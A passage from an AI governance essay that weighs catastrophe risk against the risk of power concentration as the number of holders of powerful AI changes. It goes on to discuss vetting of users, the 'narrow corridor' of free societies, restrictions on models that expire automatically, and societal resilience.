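The table below sets *q* at 20%. It sets *m* at 0.1% with ordinary defences and at 0.01% with stronger ones, such as better software security.

| Holders | Catastrophe, ordinary defences | Catastrophe, stronger defences | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.02% |

The total risk is lowest at about 14 holders, or √(q/m), with ordinary defences, and at about 45 with stronger ones. A society that is harder to harm can therefore let more people have powerful AI and give less power to those who control access.

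A criminal gang is more likely than a hospital to use powerful AI to attack a power grid, so a company or government can lower the risk by vetting users. But vetting gives power to whoever does it. A government could refuse access to a newspaper that criticised it, and a company could refuse a rival. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would limit such abuses. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had none of these, at least at first.

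The table is also too optimistic about holders that all answer to the same government, since one president could give orders to all of them. Spreading models to other countries would protect better against this, but no single country's safety rules would then cover all the models.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government with automated surveillance and obedient AI officials could become despotic. If private groups had AI that the government couldn't match, the government might no longer be able to protect people or enforce its decisions.

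A country could also move in both directions at once, with a government too weak to regulate a leading AI company but strong enough to use that company's products to watch every citizen. Giving the government more power would then solve only one of these problems. Bullock and his co-authors recommend technical safeguards, human oversight inside government agencies and rules that can adapt as AI changes. Adaptable rules carry some risk, because an official who can change them quickly can also do so to favor a friend.

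Restrictions that expire automatically would fit this approach. Mythos Preview's five-month lead suggests that a restriction can give defenders some time to prepare but won't keep an ability scarce for long. If a restriction ended after six months unless a legislature renewed it, officials would have to justify keeping it, even if the public had stopped paying attention. Six months might be too short for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and physical defences take longer to build than software fixes.

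*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand and recover from attacks and accidents even if dangerous AI is widely available. For example, laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities can test wastewater for new diseases, and programmers can use AI to prove that important software is free of certain flaws.

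Resilience could also protect democracy by making catastrophes rarer. After a catastrophe, frightened voters might let one authority take control of all frontier AI, and it might never give that control back. Many defences last without public attention. For example, a repaired program stays repaired after people have forgotten the flaw. Others need regular funding, such as disease monitoring, which governments often cut when there has been no recent epidemic.

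Kapoor and his co-authors also call for institutional reform, which resilience alone can't replace. Secure software and disease monitoring protect people from criminals, terrorists and accidents, but they would not stop a president with an army of loyal machines.
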